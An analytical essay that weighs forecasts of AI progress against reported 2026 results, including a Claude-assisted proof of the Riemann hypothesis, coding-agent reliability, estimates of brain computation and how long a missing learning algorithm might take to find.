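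In August, Anthropic described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the best-known open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes in the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single vertical line. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the problem. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked again, and the model spent a day and a half running about 60 copies of itself, which did numerical checks and refereed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

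The model proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, though it did not prove the hypothesis. The previous best, after decades of human work, was 41.6 per cent. The proof combines recent results by several number theorists with a paper from 2000, in a way that none of them had tried. Anthropic didn't expect the technique to lead to a full proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

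On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof, made with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran it through several independently written checkers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and found no errors.

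Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasts on Metaculus put a solution around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as late as July. Many forecasters there seldom update their entries, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than those dates, but still much later than 2026. Claude did no better than the humans, answering 0.05 per cent when a user asked it for the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days.

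Humans contributed much more to this proof than to the August result. Alpöge had seen how two different ideas fitted together in a simplified problem, and steered the work towards a situation where the same trick might apply. By his account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof imitates an older argument that relies on zeros repeating. Whole numbers offer no direct equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a chain of transformations. Claude proposed that the chain's length be the square root of the size of the sum they were trying to control, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The proof was finished about six weeks after the first entry in his timeline.

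### Software and AI research

The evidence from software is more mixed. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counts three marked jumps in the ability of coding agents, starting with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Redwood Research, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, expected that by the end of 2026 agents would manage software jobs worth years or even decades of human work about half the time, if the results were easy to check and the jobs needed few new ideas. At 90 per cent reliability, it expected them to manage jobs worth hours or days of human work.

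That gap is bigger than random slips would produce. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of ruining a project in every hour of work. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is then

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Setting the left side to 0.9 gives $t \approx 0.15h$, so an agent with a horizon of one year at 50 per cent should have a horizon of about eight weeks at 90 per cent. If the true figure is a few days, some fairly short tasks must defeat the agent again and again while others that are a hundred times longer go through. Ruthenis's scatter of points would look like that.

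The time saved was modest at first. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at the leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast soon afterwards. Later figures are much larger, but they measure something else. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and leading work under supervision can mean several different things, so the increase is more informative than the 26 per cent figure itself.

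*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) bears more directly on the argument about judgement. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing which experiment to run is close to the "recognition function" for good ideas that Ruthenis thought LLMs lacked and would not easily acquire.

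### How the predictions did

| Ruthenis's prediction, March 2025 | What happened by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | The best model reached 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier in September 2026 | Right, but about nine months early |
| Longer reasoning will probably not solve mathematics | AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture and, with a human expert, proved the Riemann hypothesis | Looking wrong |
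| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | GPT-5 brought no great jump; GPT-6 Astra all but completed FrontierMath | Fair for GPT-5, wrong for GPT-6 |
| Agents will fail outside fixed environments and in complicated programs | Agents often finish very large software jobs, but not reliably | Mostly wrong |
| Talk of programmers becoming ten times as productive is greatly overstated | Research engineering sped up by 1.4 to 1.6 times in early 2026 | Right at the time |
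| Reports of autonomous innovation will prove misleading or cherry-picked | A Claude model improved the bound on zeta zeros with no mathematical guidance | Wrong in mathematics |
| Training on checkable tasks will not carry over to uncheckable ones | Models choose AI experiments well, on tasks with measurable results | Undecided |
| Other views of AI progress will lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Expert opinion swung towards short timelines in early 2026 | Wrong |
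| LLMs will still be tools in the 2030s, and AGI will need another approach | Not yet due | Open |

When Ruthenis wrote about GPT-6, he had in mind models that differed from earlier ones mainly in scale, trained by about 2029 with thousands of times as much compute. The GPT-6 that OpenAI released in 2026 is therefore not a clean test of his view of scale alone.

The entry on autonomous innovation counts most against him, because he had said exactly what was wrong with earlier reports. In one of them, scientists had given an LLM a problem they already knew was ripe for solving, then picked the right hypothesis from its list. Neither objection applies to the August result. Sumner asked for something that looked hopeless, couldn't have told a good idea from a bad one, and got a theorem about a neighbouring question. The result shows that such attempts can work, but not how often, because companies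 publish their successes more readily than their failures.

Ruthenis has changed his view of what success in mathematics would show about AI, but not his forecast. In a later account of his position, he thinks LLMs could become able to prove in hours a precisely stated theorem that would take a mathematician ten years, without becoming AGI. People can hold only a few ideas in mind at once and learn only one lifetime's worth of mathematics, so they often have to invent a concept to get past an obstacle. An LLM can work with far more text at once and draw on obscure theorems from every branch of the subject, so it can sometimes find an existing tool where a person would need a new one.

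When he wrote this, the reports he knew of described LLMs helping mathematicians mainly with literature searches and proofs. He put about 80 per cent on outcomes in which LLMs neither reach AGI nor cause a catastrophe. In the discussion below the original post, he had put the chance that somebody could build something capable of takeoff out of LLMs at 20 per cent, so his confidence had hardly changed. He revised the exception before the big results came in, which is more respectable than doing it afterwards, but the revision removed the clearest way to show that the forecast was wrong.

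### Does checkability explain the successes?

The most common reply to the mathematical results is that proofs are checkable, so training on checkable tasks should work well for them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is impatient with such replies. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Now some people answer each new success by naming the next thing AI can't do. This complaint fairly applies to Ruthenis's original post, which was sceptical of paradigm shifts "even in 'hard' domains". But it doesn't refute the reply, because an argument can be sound even if people adopted it late.

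Ease of checking doesn't seem to fully explain where progress has been fastest. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public data from August, found that the discovery of security flaws in software had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results somewhat. It found no dramatic change in the discovery of optimisations, meaning better solutions to problems that already have a score, even though few things are easier to check than whether one score beats another. The number of easy discoveries people had left behind may also matter. The survey covers only what people have published, and it predates the autumn's results.

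A program that checks the final result also gives little help during a project. Lean can confirm a finished proof, but it could not have identified which of the August model's first 650 ideas deserved another day, or shown that the fraction of zeros on the line was a better target than the whole hypothesis. The model made those choices with no program to score them. If training on final answers teaches a model to make such choices well, then at least some research judgement develops alongside the skill that can be checked. *TasteVal* suggests the same for machine learning experiments. Both cases end in a measurable result, so neither covers fields such as philosophy or long-range strategy, where people disagree for decades about what counts as success.

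Even if present methods fall short in those fields, that might not limit AI much. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Researchers can certainly test whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, so an LLM that never became AGI might still search for an algorithm that would produce it.

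### Long projects and new concepts

A more durable reply is that people still run the long projects. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast from the science magazine Quanta. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and repeatedly guided it with expert knowledge, whereas OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. AI can therefore do much short research unaided, but the most famous result so far needed guidance from someone who had thought about the problem since he was a student.

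This may be a limit on project length that rises every few months, as METR's measurements suggest. If so, Alpöge's role is temporary, much as programmers' constant supervision of coding agents partly ended during 2026. Or it may come from frozen weights, in which case agents will manage ever longer jobs of a familiar kind, where notes are enough, but will keep losing their way on projects that require them to build up a new understanding. The gap between 50 and 90 per cent reliability fits the second explanation slightly better, but easy-to-check software jobs are a poor test of it because few require new understanding.

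Other sceptics accept that AI can prove hard theorems but deny that it has come up with important new concepts. Proving a statement that others have posed differs from inventing an idea, such as the zeta function, that other people then use for a century. The Riemann proof is the natural place to test this, but so far hardly anyone can read it. According to Torres, Alpöge's prose versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like recombination on an enormous scale. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but as of 22 November it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. If mathematicians eventually extract a new concept from the code and use it in unrelated work, it will be hard to maintain that LLMs only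 rearrange what they have read. Failing to find such a concept would be weaker evidence for the opposite view, because plenty of good human mathematics is also recombination.

### What would decide it

A slowdown would show up in a series like METR's as a doubling time that rose well above 210 days and stayed there for a year or more while companies kept adding computing power.

A ceiling is harder to observe, because scores on checkable tasks can rise even if there is one. Ruthenis published a list of observations that would change his mind, and a commenter objected that it amounted to waiting until LLMs were already AGI. Another commenter replied that researchers have repeatedly named a task they thought only a general intelligence could do, with chess the standard example, and then watched a narrow program do it. On this argument, the tests that remain are bound to lie close to AGI, and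 the commenter admitted that nobody may be able to tell AGI is near until the last moment.

More useful tests would measure the specific abilities that sceptics think are missing. To test continual learning, a company could give an agent the same job for a year, let it keep unlimited notes, and compare it with a newly hired person. If the agent kept improving for as long as the person did, frozen weights would not be much of an obstacle. If it levelled off after a few weeks even as its notes grew, and models with ten times the compute levelled off at the same point, the sceptics would have strong evidence.

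Testing the argument from data requires a new subject, such as an invented science with its own laws and a single textbook, so that the training data cannot contain the answers. A student could learn the science from that textbook. An LLM would have the weakness the sceptics describe if it needed a thousand such textbooks rather than one. Testing judgement in fields without a checker would take years. Specialists would pursue research directions without knowing whether a person or a machine had proposed them, and later assess which had been worthwhile.

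## Is there an undiscovered method that needs far less computing power?

Even if language models lack something, a better method need not exist, and one that does exist need not be cheap. The main evidence for both is the human brain, which learns new subjects unaided on less power than an old light bulb uses. Byrnes builds most of his case on it in *Foom & Doom 1*. The argument has four steps:

1. The cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that handles language, planning and much else, runs roughly the same learning algorithm everywhere.
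2. The design of the whole brain fits in the genome, which is small.
3. That one design, without modification, produced farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.
4. A compact and general learning algorithm therefore exists, and nobody knows what it is.

The claim that nobody knows the algorithm is the easiest part to support. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. With a complete and correct theory, somebody could write a program that sees, talks and does science, but only toy simulations exist.

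### One algorithm or many?

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes gives his reasons for the first step. The layout of the cortex changes gradually between regions with three layers and regions with six. Unrelated algorithms would not blend like that, since no useful program lies halfway between one that sorts a list and one that solves logic puzzles. A single algorithm could do many jobs if it starts out useless and learns from whatever signals reach it. For example, one neural network design can learn to produce text, images or the movements of a robot.

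But anatomists can distinguish about 180 areas of the cortex, and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think evolution built specialised mechanisms into it. Byrnes treats the differences between areas as different settings of one algorithm, such as its learning rate or wiring plan. Neuroscientists have no consensus on this. Byrnes's argument doesn't need the cortex to be strictly uniform, though, because several algorithms could still make up a fairly compact design, even if they would take longer to work out than one.

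The cortex also depends on other regions. Byrnes thinks that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume learns from scratch. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards and other signals that guide learning. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone, who finds this scheme persuasive, suggests that much of evolution's innovation went into the smaller part. A 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in that part. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre. Somebody who worked out only the cortex would have a powerful learning system without the signals that guide what it learns.

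Byrnes doesn't expect this to delay anyone for long. Engineers could copy details from the neuroscience literature, and not every part of the brain is necessary. Some people live independently and hold jobs without a cerebellum, which normally contains more than half the brain's neurons. A machine also doesn't need an appetite for salt. But it may well need something like curiosity, and nobody knows how few of these drives would be enough for a machine that has to learn to do science.

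### What a small genome rules out

The human genome has about three billion base pairs of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the whole genome only described synapses, it would have 0.00006 bits for each, so evolution can't have set them one by one.

This counts against the idea that evolution was a long training run whose results every baby inherits. Some of the wiring seems to be random. Genetically identical fruit flies have differently connected neurons in the part of the brain that learns associations. Other neurons must learn what random connections signal before they can use them.

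In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that people are born with circuits ready to learn language, while AI has to learn everything from scratch. Even a small genome could encode this advantage, because a few well-chosen biases can save a learner an enormous amount of trial and error. AI researchers would have to rediscover those biases, perhaps through a search that takes far more computing power than one lifetime of learning.

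The genome's 750 megabytes would also make a large program. If 1 per cent of it described how the brain learns, that would be 7.5 megabytes, about the size of a program with 150,000 lines. The genome is too small to specify a brain full of ready-made knowledge, but that doesn't show that a small team could find or write the design.

A simple design can also need a lot of computing power. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs. Training one still takes a huge data centre.

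### Brains or culture?

People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so the brain's design alone can't explain technology such as rockets. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), the engineer Jacob Cannell describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, about three times larger and with about three times as long to learn. He says this was enough for language, which let people share thoughts and build on them. He regards that as a jump that could happen only once.

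Byrnes answers part of this well by pointing out that culture itself comes from brains. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created one, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical text would not invent grammar. A new AI could also read everything people have already written. Cannell's account therefore does little to show that a brain-like learner would be weak.

It is a stronger objection to the claim that the algorithm is unknown. If scale and language explain most of the difference between chimpanzees and people, then large neural networks that learn from language may already have the essentials. Cannell believes this. He agrees with Byrnes that intelligence has a simple core, but thinks this core evolved several times and that researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s.

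### How much computing does a brain do?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of answering this. The one that carries most weight counts signals. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each of which passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. Reproducing the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these gives

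$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1) \times (1\text{ to }100) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. One was to start with the computing power needed to do the job of a part of the nervous system that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so the brain's energy supply limits how much ordinary computing it can do.

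Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. Both estimates depend on having the right software and enough memory. They are estimates of what would be enough, so a cleverer program might need less.

A brain that does $10^{15}$ FLOP per second does about $10^{24}$ FLOP in the 30 years (about $9.5 \times 10^{8}$ seconds) a person spends growing up and learning a profession. GPT-4's training took 20 times as much. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 500 times the brain's total. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, or 1,300 times the brain's total, for a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

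Even at the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime of brain activity would take about a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4, so the largest companies probably already have enough hardware for a learner as efficient as the brain. If matching the brain instead takes $10^{21}$ FLOP per second, a lifetime would take about 800 times as much computation as training the 2026 model.

### Byrnes's much lower figure

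Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using on LLMs in 2022. His benchmark is GPT-4, so that means $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Spread over 30 years, that is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

Byrnes explains his reasoning in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He takes low values for the number of synapses and signals in the brain, and allows one FLOP per signal. He argues that a machine could need perhaps 100 times less computing power than this estimate, because it would run the brain's algorithm without simulating its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. The comparison is sound, but Byrnes admits that he gives no justification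 for the factor of 100.

His guess is easy to check against real chips. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can do about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so ten of them do $10^{16}$:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{10^{16}} = 2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 23\ \text{days}$$

Real training runs don't keep chips fully busy. At 40 per cent use, the job would take about two months. Byrnes's estimate of a couple of weeks is optimistic but not far off.

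Byrnes's claim that training on a single gaming chip might take "many months" holds up less well. His example, the RTX 4090, can do $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per second, so training would take $2.4 \times 10^{8}$ seconds, or 7.6 years.

The chip is faster when it multiplies large grids of low-precision numbers. In a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Cannell puts its speed at up to $10^{15}$, which would bring the time down to about eight months. But he says this speed is available only for dense calculations, in which nearly every number matters. Brain activity is sparse, since most neurons are silent at any moment, so much of a graphics chip's work would go into multiplying zeros.

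Memory is another difficulty. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of its own memory, so the first estimate fits on the chip but the second might not. Byrnes still kept his 75 per cent confidence that a PC with this chip could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

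Cannell thinks training would need about 1,000 chips for memory alone. That would rule out someone building advanced AI in a basement, but many start-ups could still afford to rent that many chips.

### The case that brains are hard to beat

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that the brain is close to a limit at which no design can improve in one respect, such as energy use, without getting worse in another, such as speed. His evidence is that brains have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years and that distant lineages have arrived at similar solutions. He compares this with video games, where programmers take only a few years to reach nearly the best performance each new console allows, and no programmer, however clever, will run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari.

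He also has a theoretical reason for thinking that more intelligence requires more compute. To steer the world, an agent has to predict the results of its actions. Predicting well requires a good model of the world, and learning that model takes a lot of calculation.

Cannell estimates that the brain performs about $10^{14}$ sparse operations per second, which he equates to perhaps $10^{16}$ dense ones. He concludes that training a human-level AI on graphics chips would take $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure.

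Much of his argument concerns energy, which matters less here. Critics replied that a machine can waste energy and still outthink people if its owner can build it the size of a factory. The comparison with consoles is weaker than it looks, because games programmers already understood how to draw a scene, whereas nobody understands how the cortex learns. Brains are also far from the limit of efficiency on some tasks. Paul Christiano noted that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play better chess than any human. The human brain may also be poorly suited to science, since it has hardly evolved since science began.

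Cannell predicted in 2023 that AGI would need about as much training compute as GPT-4. The largest models of 2026 have used more than ten times the top of his estimated range, but people still run the longest projects. This suggests either that LLM training produces less general ability per FLOP than a brain does, as Byrnes believes, or that Cannell's estimate for the brain is too low. However, part of an LLM's compute goes into learning much more than any person knows.

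### Does the data gap point to a better algorithm?

The data gap between people and machines extends beyond language. AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, played the equivalent of 13,300 years of games against itself, whereas a person can become competitive in less than a year.

The June 2026 post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the difference to unfair comparisons. It describes an experiment in which people normally finished a simple platform game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when researchers made objects such as ladders and monsters unrecognisable. Most of these changes hardly affected an AI agent, which had no prior knowledge of such objects.

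If people learned that knowledge as children, we need to explain how they learned so much in one childhood. The post's answer is that children receive a huge amount of data through their senses. By the age of 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits, roughly 15 times the information in the text that trains a frontier model. Byrnes replied in the comments that people who are blind from birth miss almost all of this data and grow up just as intelligent. This makes the quantity of sensory data an unlikely explanation.

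Size is another part of the answer. The post uses a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ is its number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. A model with more parameters can reach the same error with less data. The brain may have 15 times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters, so it should need less data.

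The formula also limits how much size can help. When developers divide compute well between size and data, the two fractions are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the first fraction, so the second could double without raising the error. Since $\beta$ is about a third, the model would then need about $2^3$, or eight, times less data. But an LLM learns from tens of thousands of times more words than a child does. Size matters more when a model is too small for its task, and the post makes a good case that self-driving cars have this problem. Tesla's on-board computer has only 16 gigabytes of memory.

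The post also covers AI that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system of this kind, beats the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. In the detective game Private Eye, however, it scores 100, against about 70,000 for a person. Such systems need less real experience because they do more calculation on each piece of it. Some methods reduce both experience and calculation, but only modestly. In one 2026 experiment, practice on artificial grid patterns made later language training 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The post concludes that training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best gaming chip can supply.

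This is good evidence against inferring from the data gap that an algorithm could need far less computing power. Byrnes answered that his main reason was always his estimate of how much computing the brain does, not the data gap. That estimate also covers mental practice, because going over yesterday's chess game uses the same neurons, during the same 30 years, as playing a new one. If learning from little data takes extra calculation, the brain still does all of it within its lifetime budget, which is about $10^{24}$ FLOP if Carlsmith's central figure is right. The known methods may need so much computing power because they are not the brain's methods.

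Byrnes proposes a test in which an existing general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books, and then has 30 hours to learn to drive. He says no known algorithm could pass. The post's author thinks an enlarged EfficientZero V2 might come close, and gives a 60 per cent chance that, after about two years of varied driving experience, it would drive as well as a person. It would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer, and nobody has tried it.

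### How efficient would the first version be?

The human brain is proof that a physical system can reach human-level intelligence in one lifetime. If the usual estimates are roughly right, it does so with less computation than companies already use to train a single model. This doesn't guarantee that researchers will find the brain's algorithm before they find a clumsier one, or that the brain's algorithm will run well on chips designed for different work.

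In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates the hardware an AGI would need once the technology had matured, about three years after the method became widely known. Early versions of a method are usually much less efficient. According to an OpenAI analysis that the post mentions, algorithms for image recognition became 44 times more efficient in the seven years after 2012.

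Greenblatt expects a much larger gap. In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, he suggests that early versions of a brain-like AI might need about 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. The table shows how many H100 chips, running at full use for 23 days, would supply the compute in this and the other estimates.

| Training run | FLOP | H100 chips for 23 days |
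|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | 10 |
| 30 years at Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP per second | $10^{24}$ | 500 |
| Cannell's range for human-level AI | $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ | 500 to 50,000 |
| GPT-4 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 10,000 |
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 250,000 |
| 1,000 times the Carlsmith lifetime | $10^{27}$ | 500,000 |
| Estimate for a 2026 frontier model | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 650,000 |

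If Byrnes is right about the brain and Greenblatt is right about the first version, training that version would take as much compute as training GPT-4 did. Many organisations could do this. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, half of GPT-4's total, includes one from the Saudi oil company Aramco. If we use Carlsmith's central figure for the brain instead, the same thousandfold penalty would require one of the largest training runs of 2026.

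Byrnes expects researchers to remove most of the wasted computation before the method looks important, because nobody wants to wait a year for a run to finish when a few months of programming could shorten it to weeks. That is reasonable for waste they know about. But he thinks the most likely way for his estimate to be badly wrong is that researchers miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with more hardware. The first working version would then need a large data centre, even if the brain does little computing.

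## How long could the missing idea take to find?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes responds to an argument he considers typical of Paul Christiano. The argument is that a learning algorithm that could do any intellectual job, on hardware that many companies can afford, would be worth more than any other invention in history. Thousands of capable people have spent decades trying to improve AI, so if such an algorithm existed, surely someone would have found it by now. Byrnes agrees that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he lists several exceptions.

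### Ideas that people overlooked

Wheeled suitcases are the most familiar example of an idea that came late. Bernard Sadow patented one in 1972, long after travellers had started carrying heavy luggage through airports. But hardly anyone was looking for the idea, and it was worth very little compared with AGI. Byrnes also mentions the "torpedo bat" of 2025, a baseball bat with more wood in the part that usually hits the ball. This is a better example of a missed opportunity, because professional baseball teams have plenty of money and care about tiny advantages. Its benefit was small, though, and people overlook small benefits more easily than huge ones.

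Bitcoin is a stronger precedent. Its pseudonymous inventor published the nine-page design in 2008, using cryptographic methods from the 1970s and 1990s. Enthusiasts had been trying to create digital cash without a bank for about a decade, and the methods they needed were already available. But they were a small community of hobbyists, not an industry.

Byrnes says that nuclear chain reactions are "arguably" another case. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932, and Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction the following year, but he didn't know of an element that would sustain one. Enrico Fermi's group split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and nobody recognised this until the end of 1938. The first reactor ran four years later. Physicists therefore overlooked the evidence for only about four years. Byrnes anticipates the objection that nuclear physics had to come first, and replies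 that AI may also require some basic understanding that is still missing. If so, chain reactions are a precedent for missing science holding up a field, however much people want the result.

The closest example is causal inference, the study of when data can show that one thing causes another. Researchers were confused about it for decades, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework based on diagrams. The geneticist Sewall Wright had drawn similar diagrams around 1920, some 70 years earlier. A simple idea about learning from data can evidently stay undeveloped for that long, even when it needs no new equipment. But no trillion-dollar industry stood to gain from this idea, as one does from the missing idea in AI.

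These cases show that a valuable idea can go unnoticed, but not that this is likely in a field with as many researchers as AI has.

How long people have been able to test the idea also matters. If human-level learning takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP, hardly any training run before 2022 was large enough for even one full test, so it is not surprising that the search has failed so far. But Byrnes guesses $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and OpenAI used about 15 times as much to train GPT-3 in 2020. By his figure, the leading laboratories have had enough hardware for years. The less compute the missing method needs, the more surprising it is that nobody has found it, so Byrnes's view requires the idea to be very hard to think of.

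### The Riemann hypothesis as a comparison

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that an idea can be that hard to find. When he wrote in June 2025, nobody had proved it, although a proof would have brought a million dollars and lasting fame. He imagined a critic objecting that companies would have solved it if they had spent billions on it, as they had on AI, and replied that this was possible but not certain. He also argued that a hard problem can have a simple solution, since many proofs look elegant afterwards but took a lot of work to discover.

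Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude had a proof. This supports Byrnes in one respect. Good mathematicians had failed for 167 years to find something that existed, so a long run of failures is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

Smaller discoveries of 2026 support him too. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, the problem may have been simpler than people expected, with "a kind of mental block" in the way. In May, another OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Evidently they had been able to work on the problem this way but had not thought to.

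But Byrnes chose the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that might withstand enormous effort, and AI apparently proved it before long. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the night before the announcement asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things any more. If finding a learning algorithm is like proving a theorem, the comparison now suggests that the missing idea could be found soon.

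So far, the proof also doesn't support the hope that the answer will look simple. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages was a joke, but that the proof is still about 60,000 pages long, and that he bets most of them are unnecessary. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and Terence Tao as distinguishing a result's first proof from its "right proof".

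A short proof may still turn up, but so far the case suggests that searchers with a lot of computing power may find a bulky solution before an elegant one. If the same happens with intelligence, the first AGI will not run on the compact algorithm that Byrnes expects.

A learning algorithm that works is useful to its owner even if nobody understands it. Some people deny that the bulky kind of solution counts, but their objection would not delay AGI, whatever its merits in mathematics. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, for example, argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so.

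A more important difference is that nobody can describe the missing algorithm precisely, whereas mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a sentence and a computer can check a proof of it. A researcher who had half of the algorithm might see only a program that learns badly, and be unable to tell whether it needed one more idea or was worthless. The speed of the Riemann proof is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI could find a new way of learning.

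### Would more people and money help?

If a search consists of many separate attempts, ten times as many searchers should finish it about ten times as fast. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that research may instead have serial bottlenecks, steps that must happen in order. For example, someone has to notice an odd result before anyone can explain it, and a new generation of students may have to learn the explanation before one of them sees its implications.

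Suppose that a discovery needs 1,000 researcher-years of work that people can share, and also ten years of steps that they can only take in order. With $n$ researchers, the search takes

$$T = 10 + \frac{1000}{n}\ \text{years}$$

In an invented example, a hundred researchers would need 20 years to find the idea, a thousand would need 11, and ten thousand would still need slightly more than ten. Making the field a hundred times larger would then only about halve the wait.

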